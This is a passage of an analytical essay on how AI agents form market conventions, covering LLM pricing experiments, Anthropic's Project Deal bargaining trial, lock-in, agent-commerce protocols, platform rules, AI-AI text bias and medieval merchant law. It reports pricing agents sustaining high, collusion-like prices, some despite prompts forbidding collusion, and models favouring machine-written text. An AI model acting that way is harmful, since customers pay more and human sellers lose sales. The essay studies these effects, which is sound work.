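| Two patient, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

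Most of this fits the panel example. A short-sighted seller gives less weight to next week's low prices, and a seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't punish a price cut. Groups of three sellers reached higher prices than pairs but took longer, and groups of five never sustained them. Differences in model size barely mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

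Fish and colleagues found no such effect of impatience. They changed their second prompt to tell agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69. The most likely explanation is that this instruction is much weaker than telling an agent to ignore the future. It may even have backfired, since the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before.

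Telling agents not to collude has also produced mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

The way a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents in a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost in this market. Language models that saw all past prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they faced each other. In a second setup, the models saw only summaries of past results. Every 25 or 50 periods they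 gave a set of probabilities, which a program used to draw the prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

Evidence from real markets is older and concerns other software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This fits the idea that each seller's price depends on how it expects the other to respond, but it does not show what the programs had learned or whether language models would do the same. Some airlines, including Delta, have begun to use generative AI in setting fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data.

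### A shared convention or similar models

Sellers that run the same model may charge the same price only because they share a design, and Lee's experiment helps to distinguish this from convention. It used the four-seller market from the panel example, with the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to do as little reasoning as possible. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

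In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent opened at 2.50. They had not yet seen any prices they could adapt to, so the matching prices within each group came from the agents' shared design. A customer who saw four sellers open at exactly 3.00 would be wrong to infer that they had reached an understanding.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices then stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. Any seller could have gained by cutting its price, even if the others had followed it part of the way down. Yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The price is hard to call either a convention or collusion, because it did not benefit the sellers.

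The runs that mixed Gemini and Claude look more like a convention. The two models started with prices half a unit apart and adjusted them over about the first 30 periods. Prices settled in all 20 runs, averaging 2.08, and often all four sellers charged exactly the same price. Neither model had started at the common price, so they must have reached it by responding to each other. The profit gain was 92%, compared with 79% in all-Claude markets and 72% in all-Gemini markets.

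Prices stayed there afterwards mostly because of inertia. Across all the markets after period 30, Gemini agents that a rival had just undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Calvano and colleagues would hesitate to call this collusion, since they require a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Customers pay the same high prices whether sellers fear retaliation or their agents have stopped reacting, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to bring prices down, because one new seller with a lower price could do well in a market where nobody retaliates.

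Mixing models did not reliably protect competition. Markets with only DeepSeek agents had a profit gain of 24%, but markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini agents reached 73%. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the gain was 2%, and half the runs ended near the competitive price. This last result is firmer than those for individual pairs of models, which are tentative because none remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

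Unlike the other agents, those using OpenAI's model kept moving their prices a little towards their rivals', so their markets rarely settled. Only 11 of 100 runs that included the model reached a stable price, compared with 102 of 120 without it. When all four sellers used it, the average price drifted up to 2.62, well above what a monopolist would charge, and the sellers made less than they would have under competition. A convention needs agents that eventually stop adjusting, so one widely used model that never stops could prevent a market from forming one. Larger models, or the same ones with more time to reason, may behave differently.

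Agents can also divide a market instead of matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell and, without communicating, came to specialise in different ones. In the two-firm, two-product version Lee summarises, each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. This arrangement depends on each firm expecting the other to stay out. But the cost difference also makes one division obvious, so two similar models could arrive at it separately.

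### Bargaining one deal at a time

In the pricing experiments, sellers post a price and customers accept or reject it, but agents can also haggle. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees to trade their belongings in a week-long market, which it described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Agents then posted offers, bargained and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting their owners. Each person had $100 to spend. In the run that employees honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

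Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Many items sold in more than one run, so the researchers could compare the prices each model negotiated. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

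An Opus agent asked $75 for one seller's broken folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. A Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

Splitting the difference is a familiar human convention, and the agents may have learned it from their training data. One sale isn't enough evidence that agents in this market had come to expect it of one another. All of them were also versions of Claude, so a habit they shared could come from their common design. But Project Deal does show that two agents can haggle in the same ordinary ways and still get very different prices.

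People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave the Opus agents' deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

Bargaining instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly to colleagues. Asking an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. This was a small, friendly market among volunteers from one company, and agents that businesses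 design to win may respond more strongly to such instructions.

### Who pays

When sellers' agents hold prices up, customers bear most of the loss. In the panel market, customers who still buy pay the monopoly price of $205 instead of the competitive price of $133, and the number who buy nothing rises from about 17 to about 237 out of 1,000. In Lee's experiment, customers were about as badly off as under a monopoly in the markets that combined Gemini and Claude, and on average somewhat worse off than under a monopoly in the all-Gemini and all-OpenAI markets. Customers got almost all the benefit of competition in the market with four different models.

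Having one's own agent does not solve this problem. An agent that compares four suppliers saves its principal nothing if all four charge $205. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, argue that buyers' agents could either reduce tacit collusion or make it worse. If the agents switched suppliers to save a dollar, a seller that undercut its rivals would win more customers, and high prices would be harder to sustain. But the sellers and the platform that hosts them may learn how the agents choose. *Institutional AI* cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the agents' biases, and consumers lost out even though there was no agreement.

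Sellers can also lose money when agents bid low. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. But when the researchers told the agents in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below that value, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of it. The profit was 0.6% when the prompt instead included a reminder that higher bids win more often, so the auctioneer earned more.

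Even among sellers, the one that charges more may gain less. In markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. The lower price drew enough customers to give the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. When Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting also charged less and earned more. Competition law generally targets agreements between sellers, but these agents made none.

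In bargaining, people with weaker agents get worse deals. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, versus $18.63 when both were Opus, although the two averages may cover different goods. If better agents cost more, people who can afford them will tend to get better prices from those who can't. Repeated small losses are also hard to complain about, since each deal looks fair to the person who made it.

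None of these experiments included customers who bargained for themselves against agents. Where sellers post prices, people without an agent pay the same as everyone else, so the buyer at the small building firm would also pay $205 for a panel. A skilled person might well out-haggle Haiku, and perhaps Opus, over a single bicycle. But the agents in Project Deal handled more than 500 listed items while their owners did other things, and few people have time to bargain over that many.

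## How a convention becomes costly to refuse

Anyone can refuse a convention they dislike, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage as more of the market accepts the convention, even if nobody punishes them.

### When switching pays

Let a share *p* of a trader's partners use convention A, and let the rest use B. A deal is worth *a* if both sides use A, *b* if both use B, and nothing if they differ. The trader can expect *pa* from using A and (1 − *p*)*b* from using B, so A pays better when

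*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose a supplier earns $10 per quote when both sides set a 30-second deadline, and $15 when both allow five minutes, because fewer buyers give up partway. The threshold is 15/(10 + 15), or 60%.

| Buyers' agents working to 30 seconds | Supplier's average profit at 30 seconds | Supplier's average profit at five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $0 |
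| 80% | $8 | $3 |
| 60% | $6 | $6 |
| 40% | $4 | $9 |
| 0% | $0 | $15 |

If 80% of buyers' agents follow a 30-second convention, a supplier that switches to five minutes on its own earns $3 instead of $8, even though it would earn $15 if everyone switched. This is lock-in: a convention persists because no one gains by being the only one to leave it, even if another would serve everyone better. A supplier would switch on its own only if a five-minute match were worth more than four times as much as a 30-second one, or more than nine times as much if 90% of agents followed the convention.

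If slightly more than 20 of every 100 buyers' agents switched to a five-minute deadline together, the share using the 30-second deadline would fall below 60%, and suppliers would do better to switch too. A smaller group would lose money and probably switch back. Each trader's decision therefore depends more on how many others it expects to switch at the same time than on which deadline is better.

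The cost of switching makes suppliers less likely to change their time limits. Suppose rebuilding a supplier's stock system costs $2.50 per quote, spread over future sales. Suppliers using the 30-second limit now abandon it only if the share falls below 50%, and suppliers using the five-minute limit switch to 30 seconds only if the share rises above 70%. Between 50% and 70%, no supplier switches, so a market can also stay divided.

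### Gillette on trade usages

The law professor Clayton Gillette applied this reasoning to commercial practice in a 1999 article, *Harmony and Stasis in Trade Usages for International Sales*. A usage of trade can stagnate because a trader who is the only one to abandon it bears the cost of the change but gets little of the benefit. *Interpretation and Standardization in Electronic Sales Contracts* (Gillette 2000) illustrates the problem with a fax machine that is faster and clearer than older ones but can't exchange documents with them, so its first buyer has nobody to send faxes to.

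Gillette nevertheless thinks that lawyers have greatly overstated the danger in commercial law, because a trade can often switch standards all at once. When a trade association or similar body announces a new standard, traders who look to it for guidance can expect the others to change too. In the quote example, the share using 30 seconds would drop from 80% to almost nothing in one step, and no supplier would have to go first. Buyers of light bulbs have no such body, so even if they all wanted a different size of base, they would struggle to tell the manufacturers.

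Another way out is to pay the first movers. Gillette gives the example of electricity companies that gave away light bulbs when they competed with gas to light homes. In the quote example, a supplier facing an 80% share would need to be paid a little over $5 per quote to move alone.

Gillette admits that a central body does not always work this well, and that its officials may shape a standard for their own benefit. The survival of an old practice also does not prove that it is doing harm, since a better one may not be worth switching to. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long doubted that lock-in often keeps better technologies out.

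Gillette's main evidence was XML, a language for labelling data so that different companies' software can read it. He argued that if lock-in were a serious threat, the older web language HTML would have blocked XML, and suggested that the World Wide Web Consortium, which oversees web standards, may have helped XML succeed. But the consortium tried to move web pages to an XML-based language, XHTML 2, and gave up in 2009 after several browser makers backed a new version of HTML instead. A central body can coordinate a switch only if the companies that have to carry it out are willing to do so.

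A more basic difficulty is that the firms whose agents follow the 30-second limit may not know there is anything to discuss. Members of a trade association generally know their trade's practices, but nobody announced this limit.

### Whether agents make switching easier

A developer can update every copy of its agent at once, much as Gillette expects a trade association to move its members together. Muse's share of agent orders is more than large enough for the coordinated switch in the example. But Muse's users have no vote on its default settings, whereas a trade association at least formally answers to its members.

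Software can also follow two conventions at once. If a supplier can tell which deadline each buyer's agent uses, it can honour both. If 80% of agents use the 30-second deadline, the supplier would earn $8 from them and $3 from the rest, compared with the $8 it earns now. Supporting both deadlines is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $3 per quote, and the supplier doesn't need to persuade anyone else to switch.

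Other features of agents make conventions harder to change. If many agents run on the same model, a market that moves away from the option that groups of those agents tend to choose might drift back to it. Agents can also form a convention before anyone notices. A busy purchasing agent could have as many encounters in a morning as agents in the naming game needed to reach agreement. By the time a trade association met to discuss the 30-second limit, its members might already have built their stock systems around it.

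Agents probably make it easier for a large developer to change a convention and harder for everyone else. They reduce the cost of changing software, but a firm still has to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and reorganise its stock. This is an inference from the model and the naming-game experiments.

### The protocols for agent commerce

A protocol can settle a question before agents have formed a habit. At least seven now cover parts of what a shopping agent does.

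| Protocol | First published by | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | How a model calls outside tools and sources of data |
| Agent2Agent | Google, April 2025 | How agents advertise their skills and pass tasks to one another |
| x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 | How a website requests payment from software, and how the software pays |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, September 2025 | Signed records of what a principal authorised |
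| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | How an agent places an order while the shop remains the legal seller |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and several retailers, January 2026 | How an agent finds products, checks out and handles the order afterwards |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra and Meta, October 2026 | How a personal agent finds a company, signs in and gets permission to act |

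To make one purchase, an agent might reach a shop's catalogue through the Model Context Protocol, check out through the Universal Commerce Protocol and prove its authority with the Agent Payments Protocol. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) therefore describes the protocols as a stack rather than a single standards war, and warns merchants against waiting for one to win. Some of the protocols still overlap. For example, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol both cover checkout, so a shop that wants orders from OpenAI's and Google's assistants may need to support both.

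Anyone can read and implement these protocols, but who controls changes to them varies. In 2025 Google transferred Agent2Agent, and Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol, to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. OpenAI and Stripe, however, made themselves the maintainers of the Agentic Commerce Protocol when they launched it. The companies behind the commerce protocols also have market positions to protect, since OpenAI and Google run assistants, Stripe processes payments and Shopify hosts shops.

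The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, is the newest. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to businesses, announced it on 6 October. According to *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026), Sierra and Meta are developing it with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. A participating company puts a file at a fixed address on its website, which agents read to learn how to sign in and what they can do. In the hotel example on the protocol's site, any agent can search for rooms, but it can see reservations only after the guest signs in, and can book only with the guest's approval. Without such a system, a company can only block an agent or let it do everything the user can.

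The October draft also set some defaults. In *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, Charles (2026) explains that sessions start signed out and that each company sees a different identifier for the same person, so it can't learn who that person is elsewhere. For an important action, the company proposes specific terms, and the person approves that exact version. The approval presumably doesn't cover a price that changes while the person is deciding. The independent tracker poppy.md noted in *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) that customers could choose only read-only or write access, with finer limits planned. Neely expects most customers to accept whatever permissions the agent recommends, in which case whoever sets the defaults in effect sets the standard.

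The protocol also spread through defaults, so many shopkeepers have adopted it without deciding to. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post that cites Sierra's announcement, reports that every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it first on every site it visits.

The developers released version 1.0 within six weeks of the October announcement, so they could change the protocol quickly. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four still had files in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. This shows that even automatic publishing doesn't update every site at once, though a delay this soon after a release is not lock-in.

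So far a shop loses little by ignoring any one protocol, because most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages. Large companies also hedge across protocols. Dina (2026) observed in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify already belonged to a rival protocol run by Visa. A shop would lose much more by ignoring a protocol if agents stopped using web pages, or if shops and platforms blocked the agents that still used them.

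### Exclusion by platforms and card networks

A platform can make refusal much more expensive by excluding those who refuse. Suppose a marketplace requires the 30-second limit and suspends suppliers that ignore it. If the expected loss from suspension is $5 per quote, the share of buyers' agents needed to make 30 seconds worthwhile falls from 60% to (15 − 5)/25, or 40%. If the expected loss is more than $15, suppliers will comply even if no buyer's agent uses the 30-second limit, so the rule no longer depends on a convention.

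Platform terms are written rules, not emergent conventions, and the law firm FBT Gibbons argues that they work more like private regulation than ordinary contracts. Platforms post standard terms without negotiating them, keep the right to change them unilaterally, and can usually suspend a business with little or no notice. A small merchant that has built its software around Amazon's tools probably can't bargain over the terms and may not be able to leave without serious losses.

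FBT Gibbons points to several sudden changes by platforms. In 2023, Twitter restricted access to its data and Reddit raised its prices for access, which wrecked businesses that depended on that access. In 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp business terms to restrict access by AI providers. Platforms could also limit what a merchant may tell a customer's agent, such as whether the same product costs less on the merchant's own site.

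Someone who uses an agent may have to satisfy several sets of terms at once. A shopper's contract with an agent company may allow automated purchases, while the shop's terms permit only purchases a person starts and the platform's terms forbid automation the platform has not approved. If the purchase goes wrong, the outcome may depend on which contract governs that failure.

Defenders of the platforms can reply that a company has the right to decide who uses its property, and that controls on automation help prevent fraud. FBT Gibbons accepts that its comparison with regulation is debatable and that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. Its case is strongest where a business can't realistically leave. For such relationships, the European Union requires at least 15 days' notice of changed terms, and 30 days' notice with reasons before a platform ends a business's access altogether. FBT Gibbons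 found nothing comparable in the United States.

Platforms can also ask a court to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March, according to FBT Gibbons' *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026), but such an order does not decide the dispute.

Card networks reach further than any single platform. Visa and Mastercard write rules for the banks in their networks, and the banks that handle shops' card payments pass those rules on in their own contracts. A shop that breaks the rules can lose the ability to take cards. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud or serious breaches of the rules, and banks check it before accepting a new merchant. Other banks may therefore turn away a shop that one bank has dropped, much as merchants' associations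 once shut out traders who defied them. If the networks required agents to identify themselves in a certain way, few online shops could realistically refuse.

### Costs for people without agents

Conventions among agents can harm people who have never used one. Sellers who write their own product descriptions, for example, may lose sales because agents prefer machine-written ones. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, so the models had the facts without the original wording.

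Each of the five models then saw the human and machine versions in both orders and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written the texts. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
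|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The results for papers and films are hard to interpret, because people also preferred GPT-4's versions, which may have been better. The product results are more striking, since models and people had opposite preferences. But only six people, assistants rather than real shoppers, judged each set of items, and the models are now old. Not every model prefers machine-written text, either. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the study's first version, found that a small Qwen model chose the machine-written product text only 52% to 56% of the time.

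Researchers also disagree about what the models respond to. Yu (2025) pointed out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that no text was labeled with its author, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship as such. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reply to Yu et al* that shops often hire professionals to write their descriptions, so poor human writing is an unlikely explanation. A lost sale hurts the seller whichever explanation is right.

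Sellers have more reason to care whether each model prefers its own writing, because they would then need a different description for each buyer's agent. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so one well-written machine description would have appealed to all of them. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts decided the choice for 40% of items in a typical run, which suggests that a seller's position in a list could matter as well as the wording of its description.

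*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) provides evidence that a model may favour résumés it wrote over those written by people or competing models, according to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*. A job applicant might then need to guess which model the employer uses.

Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax", which sellers would have to pay to avoid discrimination. The product figures give a rough idea of when it would be worth paying. Let *s* be the share of buyers who let an agent choose, and suppose two sellers offer the same product, one with a description by GPT-4 and the other with a human one. If the percentages in the table carried over to sales, the machine-written description would win more than half of them when

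0.89*s* + 0.36(1 − *s*) > 0.5

which is true when *s* is above about 26%. Beyond that point, each seller does better with a machine-written description whatever the other does. This isn't a convention, because neither the sellers' best choices nor the models' preferences depend on what others do. But most buyers could still be people, who would be reading descriptions that they like less. Agents still place so few orders that most sellers have little reason to pay yet.

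Buyers without agents can also lose a service when too few of them are left to support it. Suppose a supplier spends $3,000 a month to keep quotes open for five minutes for customers who buy in person or by hand. If these customers place 500 orders a month at $15 profit each, the service brings in $7,500. If agents take over 350 of those orders, the remaining 150 bring in only $2,250, and the supplier would save money by closing the service. The buyer at the small building firm then has to answer within 30 seconds, even though the supplier would still make $15 on each order placed the old way.

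## How merchants made and enforced rules without a legislature

Besides relying on market pressure, traders have often set up their own ways of judging and punishing rule-breakers. The most famous example is the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, commercial rules that medieval merchants supposedly made for themselves. Historians have found little evidence that it existed in that form, though advocates of private regulation cite it as proof that trade can produce its own law. Several later trades have policed themselves successfully.

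### The story of the law merchant

In the standard story, trade between distant parts of Europe revived from about the eleventh century, when no ruler could enforce a contract far beyond his own lands. Merchants who travelled from fair to fair developed shared customs. They settled disputes in their own courts, with fellow merchants as judges, and stopped trading with anyone who ignored a judgment. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, explain that people called these "dusty feet courts" because the travellers' shoes were dusty. Benson (2010), another defender of the story, argues that international trade needed commercial law that merchants from different places recognised and could enforce.

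*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) separates three claims within the story: that the law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal systems, and that it came from custom. If the last two were both true, traders' habits would have become law without help from any ruler.

### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, tried to explain how judges without police could have kept merchants honest. Their model starts with a single deal, in which each trader can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains *α*, which is more than 1, and the other loses *β*. The payoff table lists the row trader's payoff first.

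| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1, 1 | −*β*, *α* |
| Trader cheats | *α*, −*β* | 0, 0 |

If two merchants meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Reputation can prevent this if other merchants learn who has cheated and refuse to deal with him. In a large trading community, however, they may not find out. In the model, no two traders meet twice and none knows another's past, so all of them cheat unless some institution informs them of it.

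The institution is a judge who keeps records. Each deal then has six steps:

1. Each trader may ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. The query costs *Q*.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who was cheated can complain, at a cost of *C*, but only after having made a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages of *J*. In the basic model, the judge always discovers the truth.
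5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* if, for example, the cheat has to sell land to raise the money.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment.

Traders deal honestly only if both have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment. Nobody can force a cheat to pay, but one who refuses loses all future honest trade. Here *δ* is the value today of a dollar earned in the next deal, not the next week. Honesty then pays, and so do querying, complaining and paying damages, when

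(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)]

The left side is the value of all future honest deals, which must be at least as large as the damages, or the cheat will refuse to pay them. The right side sets two minimums for the damages, which must be at least as large as the cheat's gain and at least as large as the victim's cost of complaining.

Suppose an honest deal earns each trader $100, cheating earns $300, a query costs $20 and a complaint costs $100. If damages reach the victim in full, they must be at least $200. A cheat will pay $200 to keep a series of deals worth $80 each only if 80*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 200, so *δ* must be at least 0.71. In one harsher case that Milgrom and colleagues calculate, cheating is worth seven times as much as an honest deal, queries use up a third of the profit and half of any payment is lost in the transfer, but traders still stay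 honest if *δ* is 0.9.

The rule that only those who made a query can complain gives traders a reason to check a partner's record. Checking helps to deter cheating across the whole community, but a trader might otherwise prefer to save the $20. Under this rule, a trader who skips the check gives up the right to damages, so the partner can cheat without consequence.

A judge who controls reputations could demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse if they expect one bribe to lead to further demands, because they lose only the current deal by refusing. In the $100 example, this requires *δ* to be at least 0.78. They found it harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real cheat's record.

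This shows that such a system could work, but not that medieval merchants had one. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the great fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, did not have to make queries. Instead, those who ran the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing. The mathematics also does not require the judge to be a merchant or to be independent of the local ruler.

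### What the records of the fairs show

The rulers of Champagne were heavily involved in its fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the counts protected travelling merchants, policed the fairs and ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s the counts had appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could seize goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could often choose between the counts' courts, town courts and church courts. In 1278, for example, a Florentine merchant went before the mayor's court in Provins to record that he had received payment of a debt from the fair. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition between the courts encouraged them to judge foreigners fairly.

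It was public authorities who threatened to exclude merchants. When Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The legal historian Emily Kadens adds that the fair-wardens began using bans regularly to enforce contracts only in the 1260s and 1270s, when the fairs were already losing importance as places to buy and sell goods. So such bans can't explain why the fairs grew.

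The records of the English fair at St Ives, in Huntingdonshire, show a similar pattern. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002) examines court rolls written between 1270 and 1324, the fullest surviving set from any English fair of the period. The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey under a royal grant of 1110. The abbot's representatives appointed the court's officers, his men seized the goods of absent defendants, and the fines went to his treasury. In 1293 a plaintiff complained that a woman's servant had tried to seize his goods, when only the abbot and his bailiffs had the authority to do so.

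Merchants helped to decide cases. According to the *Courts of Pyepowder Act 1477* ("pyepowder" comes from the French for "dusty feet"), merchants at a fair had long tried the disputes that arose there. But Sachs points out that unfree tenants also helped to give judgment in the courts of their lords' manors, and nobody takes that as evidence that they governed themselves. Dalhuisen (2008), in *Custom and Its Revival in Transnational Private Law*, accepts that the early law merchant was not uniform but still calls it and its courts autonomous, a description that is hard to apply to St Ives.

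Kadens gives an example of how much merchants' rules varied. Many ports agreed that after a shipwreck, merchants owed the shipowner freight only on the goods saved, but they disagreed about how much. Suppose a ship sank out of sight of port, three-quarters of the way through its voyage, and the freight on the saved goods would have been $100.

| Source of the rule | Freight due |
|---|---|
| One rule in the law of Lübeck | $50 |
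| Another rule in the law of Lübeck | $100 |
| Statutes of the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns | $75 |
| A Danzig judgment of 1428–29 | $100 |

Kadens uses merchants' handbooks to answer a possible defense of the story, that unwritten customs leave few traces and so the lack of evidence proves little. Merchants wrote many handbooks, which covered weights, prices, bookkeeping and bills of exchange in detail, but she found none that set out a body of customary sales law shared by long-distance traders. The handbooks' writers assumed that a merchant would learn the law of each town, with help from brokers and innkeepers.

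The phrase "law merchant" was used only in England and mostly referred to faster court procedures. Lawyers and writers recast it as a universal law in the seventeenth century, during a struggle over which English courts should hear commercial cases.

Some of the story survives this criticism. Merchants developed important practices, including marine insurance and bills of exchange, which let them move money between cities without carrying coins. These practices spread slowly, and legislation often followed. Some merchants also had their own courts, though these applied the rules of a particular group. Flemish guilds, for example, required members trading at English fairs to take disputes with one another to a judge the guild had elected. Sachs's later essay, *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012), concludes that the court at St Ives attracted merchants because it could both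 damage a wrongdoer's reputation and compel compliance. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens, 2004) similarly argues that merchants' customs might not have worked without public power behind them.

### The Maghribi traders

Historians and economists have had a similar dispute about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. A merchant in Egypt often had to trust an agent in Sicily to sell his goods and send back the money. The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the traders dealt with this problem by forming a coalition, whose members hired one another as agents, reported misconduct in their letters and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation. In one of Greif's examples, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing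 with an agent in Jerusalem whom a trader had accused of embezzlement.

Greif's theory also explains why merchants would join a boycott of an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom others will not hire has less future income to lose, so he has more reason to cheat his next employer. Each merchant therefore does better to hire an agent with a clean record.

In a separate 2012 article, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the Maghribi traders' letters do not show a closed coalition or collective boycotts, and that the traders also used courts. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that lawsuits were rare. The historian Jessica Goldberg, who also studied the letters, found that the merchants relied on both reputation and legal procedures. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) count the Maghribi traders and the Champagne fairs among several cases where the evidence does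 not support the idea that private institutions replaced public ones.

Counting lawsuits or boycotts can't show whether reputation or the prospect of a lawsuit kept agents honest, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, traders are always honest when the system works, so the judge never awards damages. Still, the letters make it hard to treat the Maghribi traders as proof that reputation alone was enough.

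### Diamonds and cotton

Modern trade associations provide clearer evidence, because researchers can read their rules and interview their members. In a 1992 study, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, which had about 2,000 members. Dealers often sold valuable stones on credit with only an oral agreement. The club required members to take disputes with one another to its own arbitrators and could punish those who went to court instead.

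If a dealer did not pay an award, the club posted the dealer's name and picture in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges in other countries. If the dealer paid promptly, the award stayed secret. The club therefore published much the same information as the judge in the model, who reports only unpaid judgments. A New York court could also enforce the arbitrators' award.

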